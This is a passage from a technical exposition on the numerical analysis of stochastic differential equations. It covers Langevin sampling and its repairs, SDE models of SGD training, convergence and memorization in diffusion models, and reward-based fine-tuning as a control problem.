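These bounds fail for U = x⁴/4, whose gradient x³ is not Lipschitz. The table compares the exact noiseless solution with three programs that use h = 0.1, two of which are repairs explained below.

| Time | Exact | Euler | Tamed | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
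| 0.1 | 2.04 | −7.5 | 4.07 | 2.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.51 | 34.7 | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | about −4,140 | 2.44 | 1.59 |

The Euler step multiplies x by 1 − hx², so it moves x away from zero whenever |x| exceeds √(2/h), which is 4.47 at h = 0.1. With noise, X can cross that threshold from any starting point. *The Tamed Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Brosse, Durmus and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier result for this potential that if the average of X² starts at 2/h or more, it grows without limit, and single paths diverge with positive probability. Testing may not reveal this, because at h = 0.1 a step from 1 to beyond 4.47 requires a normal draw about eight standard deviations from its mean. At h = 0.5 the threshold is 2, and a single step from zero crosses it in 4.6 percent of cases.

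Shrinking the step size does not make the simulated averages converge, even over a fixed time. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden consider SDEs in which either the drift or the noise strength grows at least as fast as a power of |x| with exponent above 1, while the other grows like a smaller power. They prove that if the noise is nonzero at the start and the true process has a finite average of |X|^p at the final time, for some p ≥ 1, then both the strong error and the error in the average of |X|^p go to infinity as the number of steps N increases. The proof uses events on which a large noise draw makes the simulation explode. The probability of these events shrinks at most exponentially in a power of N, but the simulated value on them grows doubly exponentially in N, so the product diverges.

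Their simulations use dX = (σ²X/2 − X³) dt + σX dW with 1,000 steps up to time 3. For each σ they estimated the average of X² ten times, with 100,000 runs each. At σ = 4 the true value is 0.96, and all ten estimates lay between 0.73 and 0.77. At σ = 6 the true value is 1.54. Five estimates lay between 0.51 and 0.55, and the other five ended in numerical overflow. At σ = 7 all ten overflowed. The ten estimates at σ = 4 agree closely, so a user could not tell from the output that they are wrong.

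Individual paths still converge to the true ones as h shrinks, and so do averages of bounded, continuous quantities. *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (2009) proves that, for a large class of these equations, estimates of averages of unbounded quantities also converge with probability 1, because explosions are too rare to appear in the simulated runs. So a bound on an expected loss can fail in the discrete system if the loss grows with X, but it still holds for small h if the loss has a cap.

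### Taming, implicit steps and Metropolis correction

Taming replaces the drift step h f(x) with h f(x)/(1 + h|f(x)|), whose length never exceeds 1. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2010) prove in *Strong convergence of an explicit numerical method for SDEs* that this restores strong order 1/2 when the noise strength is Lipschitz, the drift is one-sided Lipschitz and its derivative grows at most polynomially. The one-sided condition limits how fast the drift can push two points apart but not how fast it can pull them together, so −x³ qualifies.

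Taming adds only one division to the computation, but the weaker drift reduces accuracy. In the table, the tamed program lags well behind the exact solution. The loss of accuracy can be severe in high dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, the gradient typically has length 100, so at h = 0.1 taming divides the drift by 11. The samples then spread out, which weakens the drift further, until they lie about ten times too far from the center. Brosse and colleagues also propose taming each coordinate separately, which in this example weakens the drift on a coordinate with value 1 by only 9 percent.

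The long-run total variation distance between the tamed algorithm and the target is at most a constant times √h, where h is the step size. For the average of a smooth quantity along a run of n steps, the bias is at most a constant times (h + 1/(nh)). The first term comes from discretization and the second from the limited simulated time nh. A step size of 1/√n minimizes this bound, and making the bound ten times smaller then takes a hundred times as many steps.

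Lytras, Sabanis and Zhang (2025), in *kTULA*, tame all of the drift except a linear pull towards the origin. They obtain a KL bias of order almost h², so reducing the bias a hundredfold takes steps about ten times smaller. They assume a log-Sobolev inequality, a drift that points inwards far from the origin, second derivatives whose Lipschitz constant grows at most polynomially, and a starting distribution with exponentially thin tails. The constant's dependence on dimension worsens as the order approaches 2. According to *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026), tamed methods that evaluate the drift at a random time within each step now reach Wasserstein and total variation errors of ε in roughly 1/ε steps. The paper also mentions a 2025 analysis whose constants grow exponentially with dimension.

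Implicit steps follow the exact solution more closely in the table, but solving an equation at every step can be slow. For dX = −X⁵ dt + X dW, Hutzenthaler and colleagues needed 35.1 seconds to reach an error of 0.001 with implicit steps and 0.0212 seconds with taming. In another example, where a formula solved the equation, the times were much closer, at 0.0836 and 0.0467 seconds. Implicit steps are also biased. For U = λx²/2, their long-run variance is 1/(λ(1 + λh/2)), which is finite for every h but too small. With λ = 1 and h = 1 it is 0.67 instead of 1, so a safety test on such samples would find too few extreme outputs.

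The Metropolis correction removes the bias entirely. The program treats the Euler-Maruyama step from x to y as a proposal and accepts it with probability

min(1, exp(U(x) − U(y)) × q(y→x)/q(x→y))

where q(x→y) is the density with which a step from x proposes y. After a rejection, X stays where it is. Under the target distribution, moves from x to y are then exactly as frequent as moves from y to x, so the target stays unchanged for every h.

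Accepting or rejecting each proposal slows the sampling. For a standard Gaussian, the acceptance probability simplifies to min(1, exp(−h(|y|² − |x|²)/4)), so the program rejects some outward moves, which removes the excess variance. With h = 0.1 it accepts about 72 percent of proposals in 1,000 dimensions but practically none in a million, where h has to fall to 0.01 to restore the 72 percent rate. For U = x⁴/4, a start at 5 and h = 0.1, the proposals land near −7.5 and the program rejects practically all of them, so it stays at 5 instead of diverging. Roberts and Tweedie suggested in 1996 using a step much like the tamed one as the proposal, which addresses this problem.

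The correction also needs the value of U at every proposal. A network that has learned only the gradient does not supply it.

### What minibatch gradients add

When U is a sum over a large dataset, programs usually estimate ∇U from a small random subset, a minibatch. If the estimate is right on average and has variance s², the long-run variance for U = λx²/2 becomes

(1 + hs²/2)/(λ(1 − λh/2))

With λ = 1, h = 0.1 and s² = 10, the stationary variance is 1.58, compared with 1.053 for exact gradients. The errors from minibatch noise and from finite steps both shrink in proportion to h, but here minibatch noise adds ten times as much to the variance as the finite steps do. Doubling the batch size halves s². The exact Metropolis correction is no longer available, because it would require evaluating U on the whole dataset at every step.

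General bounds are much weaker than the result in this example. For a tamed algorithm with minibatch gradients, *Non-asymptotic convergence bounds for modified tamed unadjusted Langevin algorithm in non-convex setting* (2022) lists earlier bounds of order 1/2 in the step size for Wasserstein-1 distance and 1/4 for Wasserstein-2. Halving the Wasserstein-2 bound requires steps sixteen times smaller.

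### An SDE as a model of training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network by moving its parameters x against a minibatch estimate of the gradient of the loss f, with learning rate h. The usual first-order SDE model is

dX = −∇f(X) dt + √h S(X) dW

where S(X) is the matrix square root of the covariance of the gradient noise. One SGD step adds noise of size h times S, while Brownian motion changes by about √h in that time, so the factor √h makes the two agree. Unlike in Langevin dynamics, the noise therefore fades as h shrinks.

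The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if, for every function g of at most polynomial growth and every fixed time T, there is a constant C that does not depend on h with

|average of g(x) after k steps − average of g(X) at time kh| ≤ C h^α for all k up to T/h

Under smoothness conditions, expected values computed from the first-order SDE differ from those of stochastic gradient descent by at most Cη up to a fixed time, where η is the learning rate and C is a constant that doesn't depend on η. This bound doesn't cover individual runs or later times, and C is unspecified, so it gives no assurance at any particular learning rate.

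Stochastic differential equation (SDE) models can nevertheless track training well in experiments. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derived an SDE for SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. The SDE tracked the loss of a small network on breast cancer data, a convolutional network and a transformer on handwritten digits, and a residual network on small photographs. They also derived a rule for scaling the batch size from their SDE for the AdamW optimizer and tested it on a language model with 160 million parameters.

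*Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the result. A smaller privacy parameter ε means stricter privacy. With fixed settings, the paper's SDEs imply that the lowest loss private SGD can reach grows like 1/ε², while that of private SignSGD grows like 1/ε. Logistic regressions on film reviews and programming questions showed the same pattern. The privacy guarantee is proved for the discrete algorithm, so an error in the SDE could make the predicted accuracy wrong but would not weaken the privacy.

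### Where the model fails

The SDE model becomes inaccurate when the product of the learning rate h and the curvature λ is large. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the discrete updates exactly for a quadratic loss. With gradient noise of variance s², the parameter's long-run variance is hs²/(λ(2 − λh)), whereas the SDE gives hs²/(2λ). The exact variance is 5 percent higher than the SDE's at λh = 0.1, twice as high at λh = 1 and twenty times as high at λh = 1.9.

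Minibatch noise also differs from the uniform noise of Langevin dynamics. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien explain in *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) that with n training examples, the noise acts in at most n directions and vanishes wherever the model fits every example perfectly. Training can then settle on a perfect fit at a constant learning rate. The theorem about exp(−U) therefore does not describe where SGD ends up.

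To see how this noise affects stability, suppose the inputs are standard normal, all targets are zero and the prediction is a single parameter times the input. With batch size B, each SGD step multiplies the average squared parameter by (1 − h)² + 2h²/B, so this average shrinks only if h < 2/(1 + 2/B). Under the SDE, it shrinks only if h < B. For B = 1, the true limit on h is 0.67 and the SDE's is 1. For B = 8, the true limit is 1.6 and the SDE's is 8. As B increases further, the true limit approaches 2 while the SDE's grows without bound.

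*On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (2025) makes this failure explicit: without noise, the first-order model implies convergence at any learning rate. The classical second-order model adds −(h/2)∇²f∇f to the drift, where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, and implies that a larger learning rate always speeds up convergence. A Taylor expansion of the loss over one step contains a curvature term of the opposite sign, so the 2025 work proposes adding +(h/2)∇²f∇f instead. For f = x²/2, the loss falls at these exponential rates per unit of time:

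| h | Gradient descent | First-order | Second-order | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | −0.32 | 2 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

A negative rate means that the loss grows. The corrected model's rate changes sign at h = 2, exactly where gradient descent's does. At small learning rates, however, the corrected model is the least accurate of the three and the second-order model is the most accurate. The second-order model becomes the least accurate at large learning rates, so a model's weak order does not reliably indicate whether it predicts stability correctly.

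For f(x) = x⁴/4, the first-order model converges from every start, but gradient descent with learning rate h diverges from any start with |x| > √(2/h). No single learning rate therefore works for every start. This is consistent with weak approximation, which fixes the start and then shrinks h. A guarantee that covers every start at one learning rate must fix h first, so it cannot be derived from the model.

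Long training runs raise a similar problem. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) bounds the average time the SDE takes to leave the neighborhood of a local minimum. The lower bound is proportional to B/h, and the upper bound is exponential in B/h. As h shrinks, these times exceed any fixed T, so ordinary weak approximation does not carry the results over to SGD.

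### Training at the edge of stability

Neural networks often train at the threshold that the first-order model misses. Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature of the loss during training on the full dataset. This curvature typically rose to 2/h and then hovered just above it. The loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones.

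A loss with two parameters, f = yx²/2, shows how training can recover after starting above the curvature threshold. The curvature in the x direction is y, and with h = 0.1 the threshold is 20. If training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 21, each step at first multiplies x by about −1.1, so x oscillates and grows to about 1.5 in size, and the loss rises roughly two-hundredfold. Each step also lowers y by hx²/2. After 35 steps y is below 20, the oscillation dies out and y settles near 18.9. In the continuous-time model, x decays at once, the loss never rises and y stays within about 0.0001 of 21. A proof about the continuous path would therefore give the wrong loss during training and the wrong final solution.

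*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) presents a differential equation for the smoothed path, whose drift includes the average effect of the oscillations. The equation accurately predicted the long-run course of training on several kinds of network, but its derivation is informal and covers only training on the full dataset.

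## Sampling from a diffusion model

Langevin dynamics can take exponentially long to move between the wells of a potential. Diffusion models avoid this wait by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps until a new image, sound or text remains. They rely on an exact theorem about running a random process backwards.

### Adding noise and removing it

In the simplest version, which Bevler and Bach (2025) use in *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers*, the forward process is Brownian motion that starts from a data point:

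dX = dW

After time t, each coordinate of X has gained normal noise of variance t. Let q_t be the density of X at that time. At a large final time T, the noise is much larger than the data, so q_T is close to a normal distribution with variance T. Many papers also shrink the data towards zero as the noise grows, which describes the same process on another scale.

Running the process backwards means reversing the flow of probability at every moment. At noise strength 1, the noise flow from Langevin dynamics becomes −∇q_t/2, so the reverse process needs a flow of +∇q_t/2. If it has noise of the same strength, that noise again contributes −∇q_t/2, and the drift has to contribute ∇q_t. Dividing by the density gives the right drift, ∇q_t/q_t, which equals ∇log q_t:

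dY = ∇log q_t(Y) ds + dW

Here s is the time since the reversal began, and t = T − s is the noise variance that remains. The gradient ∇log q_t is the score, which points towards regions where noised data is denser. A drift of half the score, with no noise at all, produces the same flow:

dY/ds = ½ ∇log q_t(Y)

This equation is the probability flow ODE. It gives Y the same distribution at each time as the SDE does, but all its randomness comes from the starting point.

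Nobody knows the score of real images, but a network can learn it by denoising, because

∇log q_t(x) = (m_t(x) − x)/t

where m_t(x) is the average of the clean data points that could have produced x, weighted by their probabilities given x. An average is the guess with the smallest mean squared error. Developers therefore add noise to training images and train a network to predict the originals, or equivalently the noise.

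The reversal implies that if Y starts with exactly the distribution q_T and moves in continuous time with the exact score, it ends with exactly the data distribution. This ideal theorem holds for both equations under mild conditions, however many separate clusters the data form.

### Starting error, score error and discretization error

In practice, a sampler starts from a normal distribution instead of q_T, uses a learned score instead of the exact one, and takes finite steps. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) uses Girsanov's theorem to bound the combined effect of these three approximations on the SDE. Here the KL divergence between the exact and approximate path distributions is the KL divergence between their starting distributions plus half the squared difference in drift, averaged over the exact paths and integrated over time. The output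 is the end of the path, and ignoring the rest of the path cannot increase the KL divergence, so the same total bounds the KL divergence between the output distributions. The standard conditions for Girsanov's theorem can fail in this setting, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation argument.

The drifts differ because the exact denoiser's prediction changes during a step while the program keeps using the old one, and because the old one came from an imperfect network. *Entropy-Based Dimension-Free Convergence and Loss-Adaptive Schedules for Diffusion Models* (Aghapour, Bayraktar and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a program that freezes only the denoiser's prediction during each step. Given the state at the start of the step, the exact prediction changes by zero on average, so the two squared errors add without a cross term. The bound then has separate parts for starting error, score error and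 discretization error.

Reducing the starting error takes little computation. If the mean square of each coordinate is 1, the error is at most d/(2T), where d is the number of coordinates. Making it ten times smaller requires ten times as much noise, but the program can take very large steps while the noise is strong.

Discretization error is much harder to control in the last steps. If all the data sits at zero, the score is −x/t, where t is the remaining noise variance, and its slope grows without limit as t approaches zero. If each Euler-Maruyama step removes 10 percent of the remaining noise variance, the variance of Y settles at 11 percent above its correct value, and reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.000001 takes about 131 steps. With equal steps, reaching the same relative accuracy at the end takes about five million. Theorems therefore often assume that the steps shrink and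 that sampling stops early, at a small noise variance δ. They compare the output with slightly noised data rather than with the data itself.

### How many steps the theorems require

Chen and colleagues proved that about L²d/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, bring the total variation distance below ε if the score error is small enough. They assume that the score is Lipschitz with constant L at every noise level, and that the data has a finite second moment and a finite KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. Unlike the Langevin bounds, theirs needs no log-Sobolev inequality. The difficulty lies instead in learning the score, which must be computationally hard for some distributions because known hardness results cover learning certain mixtures of normal distributions.

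The Lipschitz assumption rules out data that lies exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, as images may. *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. With early stopping, its bound requires only a finite second moment and gives a KL divergence of ε² in about d log²(1/δ)/ε² steps, up to further logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound without a smoothness assumption grew with d². The proof tracks how uncertain the clean image remains at each noise level. On average, that uncertainty can only fall as the noise decreases, which limits how much the score can change in total.

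*O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions* (Li and Yan, 2024) improved the dependence on accuracy. After N steps, the sampler's total variation error is of order d/N plus the score error, again up to logarithms, and the data needs only a finite first moment. If the data has a lower intrinsic dimension k, the error is of order k/N, even though the sampler is not given k. That result needed particular update coefficients, but *Diffusion Models Adapt to Low-Dimensional Structure Under Flexible Coefficient Choices* (2026) proves the same rate for a wide range of samplers.

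Mirafzali and Marinescu describe two further results from 2026. Jain and Zhang alternate ODE steps with short bursts of added noise, and reach a KL divergence of ε² in about d/ε steps instead of d/ε². Another method accepts or rejects each step, much like the Metropolis correction but using only the score. The number of steps it needs grows only as a power of log(1/ε), but nobody has implemented it yet.

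Some bounds do not depend on the dimension d. The survey lists such guarantees for mixtures of spherical normal distributions. Aghapour and colleagues bound the KL divergence by a constant times H²/N, up to factors that depend on the first and last noise levels. Here H is the entropy of the data, which is the average length of its best possible code. The bound assumes that the data takes countably many values and has a finite second moment, and that its code length is rarely much above average.

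The table gives rough step counts at ε = 0.01 for a small color image with 3,072 values. The counts omit constants and logarithmic factors. The fourth row assumes an intrinsic dimension of 30, and the last row assumes a code of 3 bits per value.

| Result | Accuracy | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | total variation ε | L²d/ε² | 31 million × L² |
| Benton and colleagues | KL ε² | d/ε² | 31 million |
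| Li and Yan, general data | total variation ε | d/ε | 307,000 |
| Li and Yan, low-dimensional data | total variation ε | k/ε | 3,000 |
| Aghapour and colleagues | KL ε² | H²/ε² | 410 billion |

The dimension-free bound is by far the worst here because it squares the entropy, but it helps when the data has few likely values in a space of very high dimension.

In practice, image generators use tens to hundreds of steps. Part of the gap comes from comparing whole paths when only the outputs matter, as a formula from Aghapour and colleagues shows. Let mmse(γ) be the average squared error of the exact denoiser when the noise variance is 1/γ. The path KL from discretization is half the area between the curve mmse(γ), which falls as γ grows, and a step function that holds the curve's value from the start of each step.

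Suppose the data consists of 3,072 independent standard normal values, the score is exact, and the noise variance falls from 100 to 0.0001 by the same factor in each step. With 100 steps, the KL divergence between the paths is about 900, but the KL divergence between the outputs is only about 3.7, because the standard deviation of each value is about 3 percent too small. The path bound requires 8.7 million steps to guarantee an output KL divergence of 0.01, but about 1,900 steps are enough to reach it.

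Even 3.7 overstates the visible error, because it adds up thousands of tiny errors. *When Diffusion Model Can Ignore Dimension* (2026) also notes that converting a KL bound into total variation can produce a saturated bound. For example, a path KL of 900 gives a total variation bound above 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

Choosing steps to minimize the bound can also produce poor samples. Aghapour and colleagues show that cutting the noise variance by the same factor in every step minimizes their discretization bound. They tested four schedules on a standard image generator and scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). With one stochastic sampler and ten steps, the schedule that minimizes the bound came last, with an FID of 68.9. Equal time steps scored 25.1, and a schedule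 they derived from the network's training loss scored 15.7.

### Deterministic samplers and distance moved

Girsanov's theorem gives no bound for an ODE, so Bevler and Bach bound the 2-Wasserstein distance by tracking the distance between an exact path and the program's path at each step. They assume that the data lies within a ball of radius R.

| Method | Equation | Network evaluations per step | Discretization error |
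|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | ODE | 1 | order h |
| Heun | ODE | 2 | order h² |
| Euler-Maruyama | SDE | 1 | order √h, or h with the exact score |

The Heun method takes a trial Euler step and then averages the drifts at the start and end of that step. The Euler-Maruyama scheme achieves the better order because its errors are independent between steps and partly cancel, but the proof covers only the case where the score is exact.

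The constants omitted from these orders are enormous. The Euler bound contains the factor exp(R²/(2δ)), where δ is the noise variance at which the program stops. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹. The corresponding factor in the bounds for the other two methods is at least the square of this one. These factors arise for the same reason as exp(LT) in the bound for ordinary Euler steps.

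The Wasserstein bounds also require the learned score to be about as regular as the exact one, which training does not enforce. To show what can happen without this regularity, Bevler and Bach add α|x|x to the exact score. A small enough α makes the average squared error arbitrarily small, but the extra term still dominates far from the center, and the ODE's solution reaches infinity in finite time with positive probability. A program with finite steps still returns finite numbers, but their averages grow without limit as h shrinks, much as they do for Langevin dynamics with a potential that grows too fast. Bevler and Bach conjecture that the SDE can explode too. A small KL divergence or total variation distance does not rule out such outputs, since neither measures how far away a rare output lies.

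For deterministic sampling, a guarantee in total variation requires control of the learned score's slope as well as its average error. A small but steep ripple in the learned score hardly moves any sample, but it gathers samples into clumps and so changes their density. Mirafzali and Marinescu cite a counterexample showing that a small average score error is not enough for the ODE. The SDE's noise smooths out such clumps but makes the discretization error larger. A developer who switches to a deterministic sampler for speed therefore loses the guarantee unless someone also checks the slopes.

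### Diffusion for text

Text consists of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its probability distribution has no gradient. In discrete diffusion, the forward process replaces tokens at random times, either with random tokens from the vocabulary or with a blank called a mask. The reverse process makes jumps instead of following a drift, at rates that depend on the ratio of the probabilities of two texts that differ in one token. This ratio takes the place of the score.

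Finite steps cause errors when the program changes several tokens at once, even with the exact score. Suppose the data contains only "yes yes" and "no no", equally often, and the program starts with two masks. If it fills both in one step, it chooses each token independently, so half its outputs are "yes no" or "no yes". If each mask is equally likely to be filled in any of N steps, both are filled in the same step with probability 1/N, so the output is mixed with probability 1/(2N), or 5 percent for ten steps.

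Dmitriev, Huang and Wei (2026) prove in *Efficient Sampling with Discrete Diffusion Models* that with random replacement, about d/ε steps give a KL divergence of ε for a text of d tokens. They assume only that the score error is small, and show that their algorithm cannot in general do better than linear growth in d. Earlier bounds grew with d² and with the size of the vocabulary. For masking, the new bound replaces d with a measure of how strongly the tokens depend on one another. This measure is zero for independent tokens, which a program can safely fill in together.

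*Sharp Convergence Rates for Masked Diffusion Models* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures error in total variation, which ε now denotes. The number of Euler steps required is proportional to d/ε times the smaller of d and the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and a lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,024 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,257 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1.1 million steps, ignoring constants.

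They also analyze the First-Hitting Sampler, which draws the time of each unmasking directly and fills in one token at a time. It has no discretization error, so the only error comes from the learned score. This is possible because a masked text changes only d times as it is unmasked, whereas a continuous path changes at every instant. However, the sampler always takes exactly d steps, 1,024 in the example, so it loses the speed of filling in many tokens at once.

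### What the bound allows for rare outputs

Suppose harmful outputs have a probability of one in a million under the true distribution, and a theorem guarantees that the sampler's distribution is within 0.01 of it in total variation distance. The sampler may then produce harmful outputs with a probability of up to 0.010001, about ten thousand times the true probability. Guaranteeing a probability of at most two in a million requires a total variation bound of one in a million. If the error is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of steps, this takes ten thousand times as many steps.

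Bounding harmful outputs directly from the KL divergence gives a tighter limit than first converting it to total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence of 0.0002 into a total variation bound of 0.01, but the same KL divergence directly limits harmful outputs to about one in 5,000. To keep them below two in a million, a KL divergence of 0.0000003 is enough with the direct bound, whereas converting to total variation requires 0.000000000002. The direct bound works because the proofs put the true distribution first in the KL divergence.

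More steps do not help if the learned score is wrong about rare outputs, which can happen even when the average score error is small. That average is taken over noised data from the true distribution, and the training loss estimates it. Chen and colleagues point out that the learned score cannot be expected to be accurate where the true density is very low, because few or no training samples come from there.

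A network can satisfy the score condition and still produce harmful outputs far too often. Suppose it has learned the exact score of a distribution in which harmful images have a probability of one in a hundred instead of one in a million, with the relative probabilities among harmful images, and among all other images, unchanged. The same noising process applies to both distributions, so the path KL between their exact reversals equals the KL divergence between the distributions, which is 0.01004. This is therefore an upper bound on half the squared score error, summed over all noise levels. The same sum for the score itself is about 7,100 with the 3,072 normal values and noise levels used above, so the error is less than one part in 700,000 and would be practically impossible to notice in the training loss.

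A separate test for harmful outputs would easily find this error, since one sample in a hundred is harmful. Developers who want guarantees about rare events therefore need to measure those events directly or add a filter with a known failure rate.

### Learning from a finite training set

The step-count theorems assume an accurate score, which a finite training set may not supply. Gupta, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) prove that the number of training samples needed to learn the score to a given average squared error grows polynomially with the radius of the data and the desired Wasserstein accuracy. The number of sampling steps grows only logarithmically with the same quantities, so a shortage of data can limit accuracy long before computing time does.

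End-to-end theorems include this sampling error. Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, obtain a Wasserstein error of roughly n^(−1/k), where n is the number of training examples and k is a measure of intrinsic dimension. They require only that certain moments of the data are finite and that the developer chooses a suitable network and suitable steps. At this rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data when k = 10 and about 10³⁰ times as much when k = 100. In an experiment on artificial images with 10 or 100 adjustable features, models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 images did consistently better with 10 features.

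*Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions with Small Effective Support Size* (Yoon and Chakraborty, 2026) proves a total variation error of order √(s/n) for discrete data such as text. The effective support size s is a sum over all texts, where a text with probability at least 1/n counts as one and a rarer text counts as n times its probability. For a given s, no method has a better worst-case rate.

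If the jth most common text has probability proportional to 1/j², then s is about √n and the error is about n^(−1/4), ignoring constants. A hundred million examples give an error of about 0.01. It would take about 10²⁴ examples to reach an error of one in a million, the level needed for the harmful outputs above.

A further difficulty is that the training loss, computed from a finite set of examples, measures the distance to the score of the noised training set rather than that of the true distribution. The noised training set is a mixture of normal distributions centered on the training examples. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) explains that sampling with the exact minimizer therefore produces near-exact copies of the training data. The ideal theorem still holds, but it guarantees that sampling reproduces the training set instead of the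 true distribution.

The copying happens because the minimizer's denoiser averages the training examples with weights that depend on their distance from the current point. If two training examples are one unit apart and the current point is 0.6 of the way from the first to the second, the second example has 1.1 times the weight of the first at noise variance 1. At variance 0.01, it has about 22,000 times the weight, so the process moves almost straight to the second example.

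A model can have a small Wasserstein or total variation error and still copy its training data. Chakraborty and colleagues prove the same rate for diffusion models that they use for the training set's own distribution, so a program that returned random training images would satisfy the same kind of bound. The same is true of the total variation rate for text. KL divergence does rule out copying, because a program that only copies gives probability zero to every text it has not seen, which makes its KL divergence infinite. Yoon and Chakraborty also prove a KL bound, which only a model that goes beyond its training examples can satisfy.

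Real models often do produce new images, and *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) attributes this to the gap between the trained network and the exact minimizer. These models are therefore useful because of approximation error, which weakens other guarantees. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives one source of the gap. In its setting, a compact network can represent the true score, but the network needed to represent the training set's score grows with the number of examples, so a network may be large enough to generalize but too small to copy the training set.

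Training time also affects whether a model copies its training images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with models trained on different numbers of small photographs. At first, the loss fell on both the training images and held-out ones. Later the two losses diverged and the models began to copy. The training time before this point grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. A model trained on 16,384 images and stopped at that point produced new images of good quality. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead changes the score, using a temperature to keep samples from collapsing onto training examples too early.

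These repairs remove a safety guarantee that copying would have provided. If a program only returned training images, removing every harmful image from the training set would make its outputs safe. A model that generalizes can combine harmless examples into something harmful, and stopping training early does not determine which new outputs it will produce.

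## Steering a diffusion model toward a reward

A diffusion model with no sampling error still reproduces the distribution of its training data, including content that its developers don't want. Developers therefore often adjust a trained model, the base model, with a reward function r that scores each output, for example for how well an image matches its prompt. Maximizing the average reward alone would leave only the top-scoring outputs, so a common objective also penalizes distance from the base model:

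(average of r(x) under p) − KL(p‖p_base)

The best choice of p is the reward-tilted distribution

p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x))/Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rewriting the objective as log Z − KL(p‖p*) shows why, since this is largest when p equals p*. Multiplying r by a number λ makes the reward count for more relative to the penalty. Preference training of language models aims at the same distribution.

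The rewritten objective also measures the error left by imperfect training. If training ends with the objective 0.02 below its maximum, the model's KL divergence to p* is 0.02 and its total variation distance from p* is at most 0.1. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to bound errors in average scores. Like the bounds on sampling error, this bound does little to limit rare outputs. A harmful output with probability one in a million under p* could still appear in about 0.3 percent of the model's samples.

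Tilting multiplies the odds of one output against another by the exponential of their reward difference. If harmful outputs make up 1 percent of the base distribution and score 5 lower than the rest, tilting reduces them to about 0.007 percent. Mistakes in the reward have equally large effects. If the base model produces one kind of garbled image once in a million samples and the reward wrongly scores it 10 higher than everything else, tilting raises its share to about 2 percent. Such mistakes are likely because reward models are neural networks and adversarial examples can fool them, as Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adjoint Matching*.

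### Fine-tuning as a control problem

Let time t run from 0, where X is pure noise, to 1, where X is the finished output. Fine-tuning adds a control u to the drift b of the base sampler:

dX = (b(X, t) + σ(t) u(X, t)) dt + σ(t) dW

By Girsanov's theorem, the KL divergence between controlled and base paths from the same starting point is the average of ½∫|u|² dt. Fine-tuning can therefore maximize the average of r(X(1)) − ½∫|u|² dt, a standard stochastic control problem. The KL divergence between final outputs alone would be closer to the original objective, but Beltran-Velez and colleagues note that these models do not give reliable output densities.

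Solving this control problem usually doesn't produce p*. The control acts only after the sampler has drawn its starting noise X(0), so it can't make promising starting points more frequent. It can only tilt the distribution of outputs from each starting point, and each tilted distribution has its own normalizing constant.

Suppose half of the base model's outputs are good, and good outputs score ln 9 more than bad ones. Then p* produces good outputs 90 percent of the time. Now suppose the model has two equally likely starting points, one leading to good outputs 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Fine-tuning tilts each one separately, raising these rates to 97 and 69 percent, for an average of 83 percent. If the starting point fully determined the output, fine-tuning would have no effect and the average would stay at 50 percent.

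No step size h removes this bias, because the continuous-time optimum already has it.

### Noise that erases the starting point

The bias disappears if the output is independent of the starting point, because tilting the output distribution from any starting point then gives p*. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless.

A sampler can be made memoryless because its noise strength can be chosen freely. The analysis mainly uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, which defines the noised data at time t as (1 − t) × noise + t × data and trains a network to predict the average velocity, data minus noise, at each point. Following this velocity without adding noise produces samples from the data distribution. Adding noise of any strength σ(t), along with a matching drift term along the score, leaves the distribution at every time unchanged but makes the output depend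 less on the starting point.

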